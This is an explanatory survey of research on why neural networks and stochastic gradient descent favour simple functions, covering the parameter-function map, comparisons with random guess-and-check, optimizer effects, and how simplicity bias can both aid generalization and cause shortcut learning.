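# The simplicity bias of neural networks and stochastic gradient descent as evidence about generalization

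## What it means for a neural network to favour simple functions

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks, and of the procedures that train them, to settle on simple functions when complex ones fit the training data equally well. Machine-learning researchers study it because it may explain why networks perform well on data they were not trained on. It also matters in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, because several arguments in that field use the premise that training favours simple solutions to predict what goals a trained system will have.

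A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Fixing their values determines the one function the network computes, such as a function that takes an image and outputs a label like "cat". "Function" here means only the input-output behaviour, so two networks with different parameters compute the same function if they give the same output for every input. Training usually means stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which starts from random parameters and changes them in small steps, each lowering the error on a random batch of examples.

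### The overfitting puzzle

Classical statistical learning theory links good generalization to limits on which functions a learner can choose. If the class of functions is limited, one that fits many training examples is unlikely to have done so by luck, so its error on the training data is a fair guide to its error on new data. The theory gives no such guarantee when the class is rich enough to fit any training data.

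Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that ordinary image networks can fit random labels. They replaced every training label in CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, with a random one. A network with about 1.65 million parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the training images. On new images it scored 9.78%, about what guessing would give. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training images but scored 85.75% on new ones. Two common remedies against overfitting, random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights, raised that figure only to 89.05%. The researchers had not retuned anything for the random labels, and fitting them took only modestly longer than fitting the true ones.

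The random-label run shows that SGD can reach functions that merely memorize, so it is not confined to a small, well-behaved part of what the network can express. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that if the reachable part were small in the sense the theory requires, the network would have failed to fit the meaningless labels, but it fit them. On real labels, training ends at functions that do more than memorize.

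In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) count the ways to label a test set that are compatible with a perfect score in training. With C categories and |T| test items, there are C^|T| such labelings. For CIFAR10, which has ten categories and 10,000 test images, that is 10^10,000, and almost all of these labelings are about 10% correct. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one solution over another that fits the training data equally well. A network that finds one of the rare good labelings must have a strong inductive bias.

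### From parameters to functions

The claim that this bias is towards simplicity, in the form that most later work discusses, comes from Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. They start from the parameter-function map, which takes each setting θ of the parameters to the function f_θ that the network then computes. The map is heavily many-to-one. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the parameters but not the function, and if later layers ignore a unit, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the function.

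Now draw the parameters at random, as engineers do before training begins. The probability that the resulting network computes a given function f is the prior over functions:

P(f) = ∫ 1[f_θ = f] p(θ) dθ

Here p(θ) is the probability density from which the parameters are sampled, and the bracket equals 1 when θ yields f and 0 otherwise. P(f) is therefore the volume of the region of parameter space that yields f, weighted by p.

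The posterior over functions comes from discarding every function that gets a training example wrong and rescaling the prior probabilities of the rest so that they sum to one. For a training set S, each function f that fits has posterior probability P(f)/P(S), where P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. Since these functions all fit perfectly, any difference in their posterior probabilities comes from the prior. Drawing random parameters until a setting fits the data, known as guess and check, would return functions with exactly these probabilities. Whether SGD does so is a separate empirical question. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* that some training recipes leave a lasting trace of the random starting point and others erase it.

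### Why a probable function must have a short description

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has complexity close to a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it.

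Suppose someone knows a network's architecture and the distribution of its parameters. She can in principle work out P(f) for every function and then give each function a binary code name, reserving the shortest names for the most probable functions. Coding theory guarantees that a name of about −log2 P(f) bits is enough. A function that turns up once in 1,024 draws gets a name of ten bits. A program that contains a description of the map, plus those ten bits, can reconstruct the function, so

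K(f) ≤ −log2 P(f) + (length of the description of the map) + a constant.

This also limits how probable a function can be. If its shortest description is 100 bits longer than the overhead, its probability is at most 2^−100, or about 10^−30.

No procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore used a version of the bound with a computable estimate in its place:

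P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)+b)

K(f) now denotes the estimated complexity of f. The constant a sets how steeply the upper bound falls as complexity rises, and b shifts the whole bound up or down. Both depend on the map and the chosen estimate, but not on f. The same formula describes quite different systems well, including the map from RNA sequences to the shapes they fold into.

The bound requires the map from parameters to functions to be simple compared with the functions it produces. This is plausible for a large network, because computing the map only involves reading a list of parameters, filling in the architecture and evaluating it on every input. There must also be many more parameter settings than functions, the map must be nonlinear, and it must not mostly produce pseudorandom outputs, which score as complex on any practical estimate even when a short program generates them. Even when these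 conditions hold, the argument proves only that if some functions are far more probable than others, the more probable ones have short descriptions. Whether a given network makes some functions far more probable than others has to be measured.

### The 2018 experiment

To count functions directly, Valle Pérez and colleagues used a small network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 units, and a single output of 0 or 1. Seven binary inputs allow 2^7 = 128 input patterns, so each function can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones, one for each pattern. There are 2^128 such strings, or about 3.4 × 10^38, and the network can express almost all of them. In this part of the experiment, the researchers drew parameters at random, without training, up to 10^10 times and counted how often each function appeared.

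The complexity measure was Lempel-Ziv, which counts how many distinct chunks a compression algorithm needs to rebuild the string. Every function that came up often had low complexity by this measure. At this size, the bound is better read as a prediction that the data supported than as a guarantee, because a program that builds and evaluates a neural network may be no shorter than the 128-bit string itself.

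The spread of the probabilities was the more striking result. When the researchers ranked the functions from most to least frequent, the frequencies followed a Zipf law, in which probability is inversely proportional to rank r:

P(r) = 1/(r · ln 2^128)

This formula has no adjustable constants. Since ln 2^128 is about 88.7, the top-ranked function has a probability of about 1 in 89. A uniform draw would give every function a probability of 2^−128, or about 3 × 10^−39. The network therefore produces its most common function at nearly 4 × 10^36 times that rate. Under the law, the lowest-ranked function has a probability of about 3 × 10^−41, hence the estimate of some 39 orders of magnitude between the top and bottom of the ranking. The law also implies that the first 2^64 functions, fewer than one in 10^19 of all functions, hold about half of the probability.

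Most of that range is extrapolated, because ten billion draws can reveal probabilities only down to about 10^−10. The evidence for the extrapolated part is that the curve fits well where it can be observed. Drawing the parameters from other distributions barely changed the observed part, and other measures of complexity, such as the length of the smallest logical expression for the function, gave similar results. Valle Pérez and colleagues also estimated probabilities for a four-layer convolutional network labelling 1,000 CIFAR10 images, and the more probable labellings were again simpler.

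### Why a mild preference would not be enough

Complex functions outnumber simple ones so heavily that a network with only a modest preference for simple functions would still almost always produce complex ones. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible descriptions, so the number of functions of complexity K grows like 2^K. With an ideal compressor, half of all functions have the maximum complexity, and only about one in a thousand is ten or more bits below it.

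There are about 10^15 (2^50) times as many functions of complexity 100 as functions of complexity 50. Even if a network made each simpler function a million times more probable than each more complex one, it would still produce about a billion of the more complex functions for every simpler one.

An exponential preference for simple functions can offset the exponential growth in the number of complex ones. If P(f) falls like 2^−K while the number of functions rises like 2^K, the two cancel, and a random draw is about equally likely to land at any level of complexity. If P(f) fell only like 2^(−K/2), the total probability at each level would still grow like 2^(K/2), and complex functions would dominate. Mingard and colleagues measured these totals for seven-input functions in a ten-layer network and found them nearly equal across levels of complexity, as the cancellation predicts. When they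 weakened the bias, the network still strongly favoured individual simple functions over individual complex ones, but it produced mostly complex functions.

*Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* (Fink, 2026) explains why layered networks favour simple functions in one idealized case. Fink's machine consists of layers of nodes, each of which computes a Boolean function of all the nodes below it, and its simplicity allows an exact theory of how its outputs are distributed. As the number of layers grows, the distribution becomes exponentially biased towards simple outputs. Layering alone produces this bias, without training or data. Fink also proves that with still more layers, the outputs collapse onto the two constants, true and false. His nodes do not compute weighted sums as those in a real network do, so the result is best taken as a proof that the mechanism is possible.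 Valle Pérez and colleagues had already found that going beyond two hidden layers in their own small networks shifted the distribution towards lower complexity.

### What the bound leaves open

The bound is an upper limit on a function's probability. Functions with no short description must therefore be improbable, but functions with a short description can be improbable too. Randomly drawn functions tend to have probabilities near the bound on a logarithmic scale, but this is true of typical draws and does not guarantee the same for any particular simple function.

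Which functions are simple for a neural network depends partly on its architecture. The identity function on binary strings has a very short program, which just copies the input, but a fully connected network has no compact way to represent the rule that each output equals the matching input. After training only on odd numbers, it does not reliably copy even ones. Recognizing palindromes is hard for it in the same way. Tasks that repeat one short procedure many times also lack a compact representation in a feed-forward network, because it needs separate circuitry for each repetition. Convolutional and recurrent networks will therefore differ in which functions are simple for them.

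Some critics regard the link between volume and simplicity as partly trivial. Any probability distribution yields a code that gives likely items short descriptions, so probable functions would count as simple under almost any learning method, even for a network that could compute only constant functions. Joar Skalse, who had some involvement in the Oxford research, conceded that the argument is very general but denied that it is empty. It requires more parameter settings than functions, a map from parameters to functions that is simple relative to its outputs, and some bias in that map, and not every learning algorithm meets these conditions. He took the theorem as a reason not to be surprised by simplicity bias, but did not claim that it identifies the mechanism. He also gave the identity function and the palindromes as counterexamples to the stronger claim that every simple function fills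 a large volume.

The experiment is probably a better defence than the theorem. A code built from the network's own probabilities gives probable functions short descriptions by construction. Lempel-Ziv complexity and the length of a logical expression are defined without reference to any network, yet in the experiment they still correlated with the probabilities.

The measure of simplicity still has to be chosen. Description length depends on the language of description, and Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that a change of encoding can make a short hypothesis long, or the reverse. They know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual function, on any such measure, to good generalization. In *Solomonoff induction* (2026), Sterkenburg argues that every predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length and so has some simplicity bias. The informative claim has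 to be that networks favour functions that are simple on a measure fixed in advance, and that real data are simple on that measure too.

Researchers use several measures of simplicity, which do not agree with one another. Besides description length, a common one is frequency. A function of binary inputs can be written as a sum of terms, each depending on whether some subset of the inputs contains an odd or even number of ones. *Unlearnable phases of matter* (2026) treats simplicity bias as a preference for terms that involve small subsets. Another measure is sensitivity, the share of inputs for which flipping a single bit changes the output. For networks with continuous inputs, many researchers take simplicity to mean smoothness or a small number of linear pieces, since ReLU networks, a common type, compute functions made of flat pieces joined at creases.

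The parity function, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, shows how far measures of simplicity can diverge. One line of code computes it, so its description length is very short. But it has the highest possible frequency, because its only varying term involves every input, and the highest possible sensitivity, because flipping any input changes the output. *Simple versus Short* argues that, until someone proves a connection, one should not presume that the simplicity bias of networks corresponds to any simple notion of description length.

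## Whether the preference comes from the network or from gradient descent

A network with randomly drawn parameters tends to compute a simple function even before training, but training could preserve that preference, erase it or add another. One view is that the preference in trained networks comes mostly from the network itself, because simple functions fill so much of parameter space that almost any method of fitting the data will end on one. The other view is that gradient descent reaches unusually simple solutions that a random search would almost never find. The two views imply different results for guess and check, a random search that uses the same network and data but no gradients. If the first view is right, guess and check should generalize about as well as SGD.

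### Trained networks compared with the posterior

The most detailed evidence that the preference comes from the network is in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020), which measured how often SGD arrives at each function and compared the result with the posterior over functions. The main experiment trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to separate even from odd digits, using 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals. Two networks counted as computing the same function if they gave the same labels to 100 test images, so there were 2^100 possible functions, about 1.3 × 10^30.

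The researchers trained the network a million times, each time from random parameters and stopping as soon as it classified every training image correctly. They also drew a million samples from an approximation to the posterior. The two samples had 913 functions in common, which held 97.70% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the posterior's. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under either method. SGD misclassified 1.88% of the test images on average and the posterior samples 1.61%, so on this task training had no advantage over random sampling. The correlation also appeared with several other optimizers, with convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, and with a recurrent network on film reviews.

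Mingard and colleagues offer a heuristic explanation for the match between training and the posterior. Each function that fits the data occupies a region of parameter space and has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training reaches it. If the regions differ in size by many orders of magnitude, the functions with the largest regions should also have the largest basins, whatever the details of the optimizer. The match should then weaken when the sizes differ less, and it did. After the researchers randomized 20% of the training labels, the functions found by both methods still accounted for 99.3% of the posterior probability but only 24.3% of the probability under training. Average error was 13.4% for training and 5.8% for the posterior.

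The experiment has two important limits. The posterior samples came from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches a random network exactly only if its layers are infinitely wide. The test set also had to be tiny, because doubling it roughly squares the number of samples required. Any two classifiers that make fewer than two mistakes per hundred images will produce many of the same labelings. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different images were nearly independent, so the match across 913 functions probably comes down to a match between the error rates on individual images. This is still a real finding, but it is less striking than it looks from the number of functions.

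They also separate the question of why networks generalize at all from how tuning improves them, and they treat the optimizer as part of the answer to the second question. With the Adam optimizer, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 more than doubled the test error, from 1.13% to 2.67%.

### Why gradient descent learns simple structure first

The case for gradient descent starts from a model that can be solved exactly. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) studied networks whose layers only multiply their input by a matrix of weights. These networks can express only linear functions, but the equations describing how their weights change during training are nonlinear.

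The relation between inputs and outputs in the training data splits into independent components, each with a strength s that measures how strongly one pattern in the input predicts one pattern in the output. In data about living things, a strong component might separate plants from animals and a weak one might separate two kinds of finch. Let a be the amount of a component that a two-layer network has learned so far, which is the product of a weight in the first layer and a weight in the second. If both weights start small and equal, and the inputs are uncorrelated, then in suitable units of time

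da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The factor (s − a) is the error that remains. The factor a appears because the gradient for each layer's weight is multiplied by the weight in the other layer, so when both are near zero, both barely move. Early growth is exponential at rate 2s, and a component that starts at a₀ reaches half its full value at

t = ln((s − a₀)/a₀) / 2s

If both components start at 0.001, the one with strength 4 reaches half its final value at t ≈ 1.04 and the one with strength 1 at t ≈ 3.45. At t = 2, the strong component has reached more than 99.9% of its final value and the weak one about 5%. So for a while the network computes almost exactly the best function that uses only one component.

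A single-layer network does not learn its components in stages. Its equation is da/dt = s − a, so every component reaches half its final value at t ≈ 0.69, whatever its strength. Staged learning therefore depends on both gradient descent and a product of layers, which makes it hard to attribute to either the network or gradient descent alone.

The point where all the weights are zero is a saddle: the gradient is zero there, but the loss decreases in some directions. Training slows near this point, escapes along the strongest component, and then slows again near another saddle, where the network has learned that component and little else. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) extends the analysis to deep nonlinear networks and finds that the first escape is biased towards low rank, meaning few independent components. Experiments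 on nonlinear networks also support this account. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes work by Kalimeris and colleagues, who found that early in training a linear classifier accounts well for the predictions of a highly nonlinear network, and that the network learns more complex functions later.

A network that learns simple structure first need not end on a simple function. Given enough data and time, the linear network learns every component. The order in which it learns them affects the final function if training stops early or if several solutions fit the data. In the second case, once the components learned so far fit every example, the gradient vanishes and the others stay near zero. The order also depends on a₀ being small. If a₀ is 0.5, the component of strength 1 is half learned before training begins.

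### How the optimizer changes the result

The size of the starting weights also matters in realistic networks. Das and colleagues varied it by a factor of 25 in a nine-layer image network trained on CIFAR10. Plain SGD with a low learning rate and batches of 128 fitted at least 99.5% of the training images at every scale, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% with the smallest weights to 58.6% with the largest. Extending training to 5,000 passes through the data left the spread almost unchanged. Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, cut the spread to 4.3 points. A well-tuned version of SGD, with a larger learning rate and a penalty on large weights, eliminated it and reached 94.2%. These runs measured accuracy, not simplicity, but they show that architecture and a near-perfect fit do not together determine how well a network generalizes.

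Muon, a newer optimizer whose users include the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, changes the order of learning. Ordinary gradient descent takes large steps along strong components and small steps along weak ones. Muon rescales each update to a weight matrix so that all its components have about the same size. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, analysed a simplified version in the two-layer linear network. For each component, the weights in the two layers grow at a constant speed, so their product grows like t². If that speed is 1 and the weights start near zero, a component of strength 1 is complete at t = 1 and one of strength 4 at t = 2. The weaker component finishes first, and training never passes near the saddles. The two methods also differ in a simplified attention layer, the part of a language model that relates words to one another. Gradient descent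 trains the layer's units, called heads, one at a time, while simplified Muon trains them all together.

To see whether this matters for the final function, Dragutinović and colleagues built a task with seven input sources and seven output channels. Every source encoded the same four numbers in its own way, and the correct output depended only on the number. Each source and each channel had its own layer, with one shared layer in the middle. Training covered 14 of the 49 possible source-channel pairings, and networks trained with SGD and with simplified Muon both fitted these perfectly. The SGD network also gave correct outputs for the pairings left out of training, and its shared layer had a rank of about four, the dimension of the underlying task. The simplified Muon network failed on the new pairings, and its shared layer had a much higher rank, a sign that it had stored the pairings separately.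 Both networks had the same architecture and training data, so the difference has to come from the optimizer.

A small transformer gave a similar result. Its task was to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of a fixed size, and training included steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When trained with SGD, the model handled steps of −2 nearly as well as steps of 2, but when trained with Muon, it did poorly on steps of −2.

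The researchers designed both tasks to reward finding shared structure. They also found a case where Muon helps by learning features more evenly, because the strongest feature in the data is misleading. Their networks were small, and they add that nobody yet knows how to train at large scale with plain SGD, because training becomes unstable. Findings about plain SGD may therefore be a poor guide to the largest language models.

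### Guess and check on small datasets

Guess and check gives the most direct comparison, but the number of guesses it needs grows exponentially with the number of examples. On average, a random labeling matches 16 two-class examples once in 65,536 tries, and 32 examples once in about four billion.

Within those limits, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, found that guess and check reached a test accuracy comparable to SGD's. A second method, which searched the parameter space without computing gradients, gave a similar result. Their volume hypothesis is that, among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well fill far more of the space than those that do not. On this account the optimizer is secondary, since any method that finds a fit will probably land in the larger region.

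Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the agreement between SGD and guess and check to the way Chiang and colleagues had initialized the weights for SGD. They trained 2,000 small convolutional networks to tell zeros from sevens using 16 images. When they drew each initial weight uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the earlier study, SGD reached 83.6% accuracy on new images, compared with 82.8% for guess and check. With a standard initialization, which scales the weights to the size of each layer, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%.

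Large weights produce large outputs. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, large outputs make the training loss almost zero, so the gradients nearly vanish and SGD in effect stops at the first fit it reaches. The scale of the weights does not affect guess and check, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive constant does not change which class a ReLU network of this kind outputs.

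Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found. These networks already fitted the data perfectly, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. The functions that generalize best must therefore occupy a small part of the fitting region, which contradicts the strong form of the volume hypothesis but is consistent with a weaker one. Guess and check reached about 83% accuracy from 16 examples, where chance is 50%, so the network supplies a good deal of useful bias on its own. SGD then removed nearly four fifths of the remaining errors.

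Making the networks wider improved SGD's results and left those of guess and check roughly unchanged. Making them deeper worsened guess and check's results, while SGD's either stayed the same or got worse. Peleg and Hein conclude that the benefit of width comes from SGD and the harm from depth comes from the architecture, at least with so little data.

### Width and depth in a solvable case

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) studied guess and check for matrix factorization. The task is to recover a matrix from a limited number of measurements. The model is a product of weight matrices, and the simple solutions are matrices of low rank. They proved that guess and check falls to the level of chance as the weight matrices become wider, but becomes nearly perfect as the number of matrices in the product grows.

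Both results have an intuitive explanation. Each entry in a product of very wide random matrices is a sum of many small random terms, so the entries behave like independent noise, and knowing the measured entries doesn't help predict the rest. When many random matrices are multiplied together, one component comes to dominate the others, so the product is close to a rank-one matrix before any training.

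The result for width does not directly apply to images. Similar images share most of their pixel values, and even an infinitely wide random network tends to give them similar outputs, which is why the Gaussian process in the MNIST experiment did so well. The result for depth is the opposite of what Peleg and Hein observed. This may be because very deep random networks often output the same class for every input, so they suit a two-class training set poorly, whereas a bias towards rank one suits a low-rank matrix.

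### Random sampling with more data

Sixteen images are very few, and the balance might shift with more data. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, went up to 600 examples in ten classes, where blind guessing would need about 10^600 attempts. They used networks whose weights are each either +1 or −1, which makes the number of possible weight settings finite, and estimated how many settings produce each combination of training and test accuracy.

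Their method, the Wang–Landau algorithm, comes from statistical physics. It takes a random walk through the settings by flipping a few weights at a time. Each visit to a combination of accuracies raises the estimated number of settings there, and the walk accepts moves towards combinations with high estimates less often. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally, the estimates are proportional to the true counts. Among the settings that fit all the training data, the most common test accuracy is then the score that guess and check would most likely get. The table compares this score, for their base model on MNIST, with the result of gradient descent on the full training set, which used the Adam optimizer and a training method adapted to binary weights:

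| Training examples | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

Pakman and colleagues interpret the shrinking gap as reconciling two conflicting results. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples and found a large advantage for SGD. Yang and colleagues used much more data and a different way of estimating volumes, and found that typical networks that fit the training data often do as well as networks trained with carefully tuned SGD. Both results could be right for the amounts of data they cover.

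The trend is less firm than the table suggests. In a deeper model the gap on MNIST rose from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 examples. A gap in percentage points also tends to shrink as both methods approach a perfect score. Random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent at 30 examples and 2.2 times as many at 600, so by this ratio the advantage of gradient descent grew. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures the same size as MNIST's, the ratio for the base model fell from about 1.7 to 1.4. These results are hard to extrapolate to networks with continuous weights trained on millions of examples.

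### When random fitting networks must generalize

A theorem can cover dataset sizes that no sampling experiment will reach. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, considered a ReLU network of width W and depth D whose parameters come uniformly at random from all bounded settings that fit n examples. They proved that if some smaller network, of width w and depth d, explains the data, then with high probability the random network's error rate is at most about

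wdWD / n

up to constants and logarithmic factors.

The proof compares the share of parameter space that computes the correct function with the share that fits the examples but generalizes badly. A large network can compute the same function as the small one using w units in each layer. Only the weights into those units must be roughly right, about wW per layer and wWD in all, and the rest are largely free. The correct function's share of parameter space therefore shrinks exponentially with wWD but does not depend on the amount of data. A network that is wrong on a fraction t of all inputs fits n random examples with probability (1 − t)^n, which shrinks exponentially with tn. With enough examples, the bad networks that still fit become rarer than the good ones. The extra factor d in the bound accounts for the precision the constrained weights need, since small deviations can grow from layer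 to layer.

If a large network of width 1,000 and depth 10 contains a small one of width 10 and depth 3, the number of examples needed scales with 300,000, although the large network has about ten million weights. This is a form of simplicity bias that involves no optimizer, with simplicity measured by the size of the smallest network that can do the task.

The guarantee weakens quickly when labels are wrong. If a fraction ε of them is corrupted, the bound on the error rate is roughly Wε, up to logarithmic factors. For a network 1,000 units wide with 1% of its labels corrupted, the bound is 10, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound also grows with width, so it is consistent with the collapse that Alexander and colleagues proved for wide factorizations. It does not conflict with Peleg and Hein either, because their 16 images are far too few for it to apply.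 The bound limits how badly a random network that fits the training data can do, but gradient descent could still do better.

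## When favouring simple functions helps and when it harms

Trained networks tend to be simple and to generalize well, but this does not show that they generalize well because they are simple. To test that, researchers have to change the strength of the simplicity bias while keeping the data and the architecture fixed. This is difficult with ReLU networks, because the scale of their random weights barely affects their prior over functions. Networks built with tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, are easier to adjust. When their initial weights are large, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and the random network computes a more erratic function.

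### Weakening the bias on purpose

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), the journal version of their earlier study of seven-input functions, Mingard, Rees and colleagues compared two ten-layer tanh networks, one with initial weights at scale 1 and the other at scale 8. They trained both on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until neither made any errors, then tested them on the other 64. The scale-8 network generalized much worse on simple target functions. As a baseline, they picked functions at random from the 2^64 that fit the training data, and these did no better than chance.

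Even the weakened bias at scale 8 was very large, making the simplest functions about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. The ratio was roughly 10^36 at scale 1, where the prior closely resembles that of a ReLU network. But only the scale-1 bias is strong enough to offset the exponential growth in the number of complex functions, and training did not compensate for the weaker bias at scale 8. The scale-8 network usually ended on functions more complex than the target, while the scale-1 network most often ended on a simpler one.

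The weight scale also affects training itself, as the experiments of Das and colleagues showed, so the prior might not be what mattered. Mingard and colleagues addressed this by predicting the outcome without any information about training. If the best functions of complexity K are wrong on a fraction ε(K) of inputs, they fit m random examples with probability of about (1 − ε(K))^m. The probability of ending at complexity K should then be proportional to

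P(K) · (1 − ε(K))^m

where P(K) is the total prior probability of all functions of that complexity. The first factor depends only on the network and the second only on the data. Their product matched the main features of what SGD found at both scales, for several targets and training-set sizes.

Both networks did poorly on very complex targets, as expected from the "no free lunch" theorems, which state that every learner does equally badly on unseen inputs when averaged over all possible target functions. Simplicity bias helps only because the functions people want networks to learn are unusually simple. The same pattern held for image data. Larger initial weights worsened generalization on MNIST and CIFAR10, and the more strongly biased network's advantage shrank when the researchers corrupted a quarter or half of the MNIST labels to make the target more complex.

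### When one simple feature displaces the others

Before 2020, most work on simplicity bias treated it as the reason networks do not overfit. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) argued that it could also make networks fragile. A classifier that separates swans from bears by colour will usually be right, but it will misclassify polar bears. Shape is a more reliable feature, but it requires a more complicated rule.

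"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" measures a feature's simplicity by the fewest linear pieces a decision boundary needs to predict the label as well as the feature allows. A linear feature needs one piece, with one class on each side. In a "5-slab" feature, the two classes alternate in five bands along a line, so the boundary needs four pieces.

In the main experiment, every example had one linear feature and up to 249 independent 5-slab features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. After training, the researchers scrambled selected features by exchanging their values between examples, which broke their link to the label. They scored the networks by AUC, where 0.50 here means guessing and 1.00 means perfect classification. When they scrambled all 249 complex features, the score stayed at 1.00. When they scrambled only the linear one, it fell to 0.50. Networks trained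 without the linear feature reached 100% accuracy from the same number of examples, so they were capable of using the complex features. Changing the optimizer, switching between standard activation functions, or scaling the initial weights by 0.1 to 10 made no difference.

The same thing happened with images. Each picture had an MNIST digit stacked on a CIFAR10 photograph. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit. Scrambling the photographs had no effect, although one of these networks could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

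Another experiment showed harm even when the training and test data came from the same distribution. Shah and colleagues made the linear feature uninformative for 10% of examples, so a classifier using it alone could be right at most 95% of the time. The other features, now with seven slabs each, still predicted the label perfectly. Test accuracy stayed between 94.0% and 94.9%, even after a search over learning rates and other settings. Training accuracy was 98.4% or higher, so the networks had memorized most of the training examples that the linear feature got wrong instead of using the other features to classify them.

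This behaviour would make networks vulnerable to distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it later meets. Suppose the simple feature is a shortcut, which predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. A network that uses only the shortcut will fail on the new data, even if the reliable features are still present in the input. Its confidence will not drop, because its output does not depend on the features that now contradict the shortcut. The argument assumes that shortcuts are usually simpler than the features people want the network to use, which Shah and colleagues offered as a hypothesis.

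The paper's conference reviewers thought its claims went too far. One pointed out that, given the no-free-lunch theorems, someone can always construct a dataset on which a simplicity-biased learner fails, so the importance of the result depends on how realistic the datasets are. Another objected that the paper claimed to "explain" failures on real data after studying mostly toy data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues noted in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) that researchers had shown the extreme form of the bias only on partly synthetic data, because there was no general and rigorous definition of a feature. The experiments show that networks can ignore almost everything useful in their input, but not how often this happens with natural data.

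### How much data a complex feature needs

A possible way to reconcile the benefits with the harms is that the preferred feature depends on the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a problem of sending the training labels in as few bits as possible to someone who already has the inputs. The sender first describes a rule for predicting the labels and then supplies whatever information the rule leaves out. For N examples, the total cost is

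L + N · c

where L is the length of the rule in bits and c is the average number of bits still needed per label. With few examples, the short rule wins. With many, the accurate rule wins, because its extra length is a one-off cost while its savings grow with every example.

Suppose a simple feature predicts the label correctly 90% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log2 0.9 − 0.1 log2 0.1 ≈ 0.469 bits per label. A perfect feature leaves no uncertainty, so if its rule is 200 bits longer, it gives the shorter total description after about 200/0.469 ≈ 426 examples. If the simple feature is right 99% of the time, the perfect feature saves only 0.081 bits per label and needs about 2,500 examples to make up for its longer rule. If both features are perfect, the simple one always gives the shorter description.

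To test this, Marty and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below or above five. The digit's shape was a reliable feature, and its colour was an easy but unreliable one. The networks relied on colour when they had little data and moved to shape when they had more. In a second test, a strip of pixels at the edge of each image showed one of a set of random patterns. These patterns predicted the training labels better than shape did, but a network had to memorize them one by one. Here more data made the networks less robust, because they moved from shape to the patterns. With less data, simplicity bias had kept them from using the unreliable patterns, which were too complex to be worth learning.

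Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The prediction depends on how the researchers measured the length of a rule. They trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative and added up each network's excess error on new examples until it had learned the feature. A simple feature, by this measure, is one that a network learns from few examples. The theory does not identify simple features in advance, but it does predict which of several competing features a network will use. It also suggests that pretraining should shorten the measured length of complex features, so that a pretrained model needs less new data before it uses them.

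The theory easily explains the main result of Shah and colleagues. All their features predicted the labels perfectly, so using the complex ones would have saved no bits, however much data there was. The experiment with the noisy feature is harder to explain. The linear feature's uninformative values lay in a recognizable middle band, so a rule based on that feature leaves one bit of uncertainty for 10% of the labels and none for the rest, or 0.1 bits per label on average. Shah and colleagues used 40,000 examples for data with 7-slab features, so switching to a 7-slab rule would have saved about 4,000 bits. A person could write down such a rule in far fewer bits, since it needs only a direction in a 50-dimensional space and six thresholds. The two results are compatible only if the rule takes many more bits on the measure Marty and colleagues use, which would mean that networks need several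 thousand examples to learn it. Neither paper measured how many bits the rule takes.

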